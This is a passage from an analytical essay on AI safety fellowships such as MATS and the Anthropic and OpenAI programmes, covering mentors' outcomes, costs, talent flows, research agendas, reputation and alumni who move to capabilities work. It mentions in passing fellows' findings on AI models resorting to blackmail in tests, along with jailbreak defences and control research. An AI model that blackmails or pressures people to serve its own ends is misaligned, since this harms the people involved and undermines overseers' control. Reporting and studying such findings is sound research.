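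A fellowship lets a lab find out which of its researchers can manage people, at fairly low risk to the lab. If a researcher supervises badly, one temporary project suffers instead of a permanent team. The fellow on that project is still poorly supervised, though, so a first-time mentor should have an experienced co-mentor.

#### Why mentors' own agendas advanced less than they hoped

MATS asked mentors what they had hoped to get out of the program and what they got. Slightly more mentors said they had helped new researchers and gained mentoring experience than had expected to, but many fewer reported progress on their own research agenda than had hoped for it. Sixteen of the 23 mentors were new to MATS, and Rocket and colleagues believe that first-time mentors expected more than anyone could do in ten weeks.

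This explanation fits the schedule, since choosing a project and writing it up can take half of a ten-week program. An agenda is a series of connected questions, and answering one may only show which to ask next. Some of the shortfall could also be due to timing, because many fellows were still working on their projects when the main program ended.

Progress on the agenda is therefore a more reasonable goal for an extension, or for several cohorts in a row, than for a single ten-week placement. One mentor said an earlier MATS cohort had produced "the whole line of steering vectors", a way of changing a model's behavior by adding a pattern to its internal activity. Vanessa Kosoy said the previous cohort had produced a researcher who was then hired to work on Kosoy's agenda. A single placement will probably satisfy a mentor who wants practice or a future colleague, but it may disappoint one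 who mainly wants help with their own research this season.

#### A larger field

Labs benefit from a larger field because it supplies outside auditors, tools and job candidates. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in AI safety, over 60% of whom named a specific field-building project as one of the most important influences on their career choice. Field-building covers much more than fellowships, and the survey could not include people whom such projects had failed to persuade. Coefficient Giving also funds field-building.

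A lab cannot keep the benefit of training fellows to itself. A fellow trained by Anthropic may join Google DeepMind, and any company can use the tools that fellows release. A lab that counts only its own hires and papers will therefore spend less on fellowships than would be best for the field.

### Costs beyond mentors' hours

A lab that hosts fellows needs someone to run the program. According to the 2025 advertisement, the leader of Anthropic's fellowship collects project proposals from researchers, helps select the best ones, matches fellows with mentors, approves spending and arranges talks. The leader also coaches fellows through disputes and manages some of them directly. Anthropic offered $210,000 to $435,000 a year for the role, on top of what it pays contractors for recruitment. The leader must also win support for expanding the program, so even at Anthropic it seems to compete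 with other uses of money and staff.

The fellows cost more. At the 2026 rates, each receives a stipend of about $67,000 over four months and a computing budget of $60,000, so a fellow who uses the full budget costs about $127,000. If 35% of fellows join Anthropic, as in past cohorts, the company spends roughly $360,000 for each one it hires. That is about a year's pay for a resident at the bottom of the Residency's range. The comparison slightly understates the fellowship's value, because Anthropic also gets research from the fellows it doesn't hire.

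The risk to confidentiality is harder to estimate. A mentor can reveal an unreleased model's weakness by explaining why a project matters, and a fellow may later work for a competitor. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fellows can work in the same building in Berkeley. Keeping fellows away from internal systems reduces the risk, but their results may then apply less well to the models the lab is about to release.

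Anthropic accepts a greater risk of leaks in its Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, where fellows get internal tools. None of the three labs appears to have reported a leak by a fellow, but this is only mildly reassuring because a company might not announce one.

Other projects end without anyone using them. Up to a third of Anthropic's fellows have yet to publish, and publication doesn't guarantee use. Petri and the method for blocking jailbreaks became part of Anthropic's work, but Anthropic chose which examples to advertise, and no lab appears to publish the share of projects that its staff later use. If a project fails, a written account of what went wrong can still save an employee from repeating it. Fellows who are looking for a job have little reason to spend their last week writing one, so the mentor should ask for a page or two before the stipend ends.

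### Whether labs take people whom others need

Before its career fair in early 2024, MATS asked fellows which organizations they would most like to see there. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI ranked highest. Akash, a commenter who works on AI policy, suspected most fellows would do more good at a government AI safety institute, at METR (which tests advanced models), or in a new organization. He argued that labs are already popular and can pay for talent in a way governments can't. He asked whether "an upskilling program for the scaling labs" was the best thing MATS could be.

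The answers are weak evidence for Akash's concern. Only 23 of the 63 fellows responded, and they were choosing whom to invite to a fair, not where to work. Kidd also pointed out that the question didn't measure how many of them wanted to found something.

Neel Nanda, who admitted to being biased as a Google DeepMind employee, defended the preference. He argued that whoever builds artificial general intelligence will need an excellent alignment team, that some research requires direct access to the most advanced models, and that labs are good places for new researchers to learn engineering. Kidd added that 44% of the cohort had worked on interpretability and only 18% on evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Labs had leading interpretability teams, while the government institutes and METR worked mostly on evaluations, so fellows who wanted to continue their research had good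 reason to look to the labs.

Akash replied that MATS had chosen those mentors and fellows, so it was partly responsible for their interests. People might also pick a topic because it could lead to a lab job. The ERA fellowship, by comparison, had planned for two thirds of its fellows to work on governance. This is a strong reply to Nanda's argument, because the preferences of the people a program admitted can't justify its admissions policy.

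But MATS could not simply have switched. Kidd said it had approached 25 governance researchers but had only four governance mentors for the coming summer, partly because other fellowships already employed many of the suitable people. New organizations were also short of money. One commenter guessed that $300,000 would cover three people and their computing costs for about nine months. Kidd thought this figure was somewhat low, and knew many alumni who were struggling to raise funds.

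MATS has since moved toward Akash's position by adding tracks in policy and in founding organizations. The labs' offers have also become harder to refuse. One alumnus in MATS's 2024 survey was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Anthropic also recruits professors through its well-paid Residency, which aims to let each of them continue in AI research full-time, at Anthropic or elsewhere. A university may lose no alignment research when a physicist leaves this way, but it loses a good deal if the professor was training safety researchers.

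*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a newer piece by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, argues that many of the latest hires at large safety organizations would do more good by founding or joining groups that bring people into the field. Its examples include Anthropic's safety teams, METR, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. If the argument is right, moving a fellow from a lab to a government institute would not solve the problem. The author's team funds and studies this kind of work, so the author is probably inclined to favor it.

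The best defense of the programs is that many alumni do start new groups. In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS said that around 10% of its alumni had co-founded AI safety startups, which would be about 45 of its 446 fellows. One of these startups is Apollo Research, which evaluates advanced models. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". A founder of Timaeus, a research group, was more cautious in the 2024 survey, guessing that MATS had brought the group's agenda forward by more than a year.

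These examples also count against Nanda's view, stated in the same exchange, that inexperienced researchers should usually avoid founding organizations, but they can't refute it because a list of successful founders leaves out people who tried and gave up.

Most of this defense applies to MATS but not to the labs' own fellowships. MATS has mentors from many kinds of employers, whereas Anthropic selects fellows partly for their interest in working there. The objection about scarce people is therefore strongest against a lab's own program.

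### Who chooses the questions

A training program can unintentionally shape a small field. Rocket and colleagues estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers in 2024, so one MATS cohort of about 60 equaled 12% of the field. They worried that choosing too many mentors with one style of research would tilt the whole field toward it. Percentages Kidd gave in the comments imply that lab employees mentored about a third of the fellows whom mentors evaluated that winter.

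Lab employees therefore had a lot of influence over that cohort but did not control it. MATS later shifted from interpretability toward evaluations, oversight and control, and describes the shift as deliberate. This is good evidence that an independent program can resist a research fashion, but weaker evidence that MATS is independent of the labs, since some of its advisors worked at them and labs also do a lot of research on oversight and control.

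Anthropic openly directs its fellows to questions that match its research priorities, including oversight, interpretability and defenses against misuse. Most of this work helps a company build and sell capable models more safely. A researcher who wants to study whether companies should build such models more slowly would probably find fewer suitable mentors there. The fellowship's economics and policy track may widen the choice, but its first projects are not yet public.

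Labs can also argue for steering fellows' research because their own researchers see problems in the newest models before outsiders do and can put a good method to use quickly. The jailbreak defense might have taken much longer to reach a product if a university group had developed it alone. For the field, a lack of well-funded alternatives is a greater danger than any one lab's choice of topics. A fellow with an idea that labs dislike needs to find a mentor, a stipend and later a job elsewhere.

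Fellows may also avoid criticizing a lab that they hope will employ them. Anthropic does publicize unwelcome results, such as the fellows' findings on blackmail, but a company can accept a test of models more easily than a paper arguing that it should have delayed a release. Papers of that kind from a lab's own fellows would be much better evidence of independence.

### Reputation

OpenAI's fellowship has attracted the sharpest criticism of this sort, mainly because of its timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that the company announced it on social media on April 6, 2026. Hours earlier, *The New Yorker* had published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. Farrow pointed out the timing publicly.

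The timing alone proves little. OpenAI had already arranged dates, workspace at Constellation and an application process, so it must have planned the program before that morning. But one of its representatives had answered the reporters' questions, so the company knew an article was coming and could have timed the announcement accordingly, though nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it did.

The closures of OpenAI's safety teams are more serious evidence. In mid-2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Next Web reports that OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Even very good outsiders who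 stay for five months and can't use internal systems could not replace a permanent team with a fifth of the company's computing power.

Supporters of fellowships can answer that the work should be judged on its merits. A benchmark is just as useful if the company that paid for it also wanted good publicity, and outsiders can check published results. This argument is convincing for Anthropic, whose fellows have published papers and tools. OpenAI has already had the publicity, but the field is still waiting for research from its first fellows, who don't finish until February 2027. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement that all of their work will be public.

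### Fellows who move to capabilities work

Critics also worry that programs train people who go on to make AI more powerful instead of safer. In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS reported that one of 72 respondents (1.4%) had worked or interned on capabilities. A correction to the report lists three such alumni, two of whom replied too late for the statistics. Two of the three described their jobs as "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The third worked with safety startups at an incubator, which many people would not call capabilities work.

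Adding the two late replies gives three out of 74, or 4%, close to the 3.7% that Kidd had mentioned a few months earlier. As with the figures on alignment jobs, the 83 or so alumni who didn't reply could change the result. If one in ten of them had done the same as those three, the share would be about 7%.

The survey found 56 alumni working on alignment, about 19 for each of the three working on capabilities. For MATS to have done more harm than good by this route, each person in capabilities would have to do at least 19 times as much harm as one alignment researcher does good. Most people would find that unlikely, though someone who thinks faster AI progress is the main danger might not. The ratio also leaves out what all these people would have done without MATS.

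Motives matter too, because a fellow who mainly wants prestige may change teams easily. In the comments, Kidd reported that mentors had rated 85% of the winter cohort at 6 or more out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk. A 5 meant the fellow might change focus entirely if safety work became too inconvenient. Mentors at labs gave lower ratings on average (7.3) than other mentors (8.0). If mentors rated all 56 fellows they evaluated, about eight scored 5 or less, and five of those had a lab mentor.

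Kidd thought lab mentors were probably stricter and had more such fellows. Another commenter doubted that people who had chosen lab careers could judge whether others were choosing them for the right reasons. The numbers are too small to settle this, but they give some support to the concern that lab mentors attract less committed people. Kidd said MATS was planning a workshop on safety culture at labs, and mentioned an alumnus who had joined a capabilities team and moved to safety work as soon as they could.

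All of this evidence predates the labs' own fellowships, where safety work has become harder to separate from capabilities work. Two of the Anthropic tracks that USC Viterbi lists, reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems, can help safety research, but they also cover standard ways to make models more capable. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship is just as hard to classify, because better judgment could make Claude safer but would improve the product regardless.

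Anthropic doesn't say how many of the fellows it hired for safety work have stayed in it. It could publish, for each cohort and track, how many former fellows are on safety, capabilities and other teams two years later.
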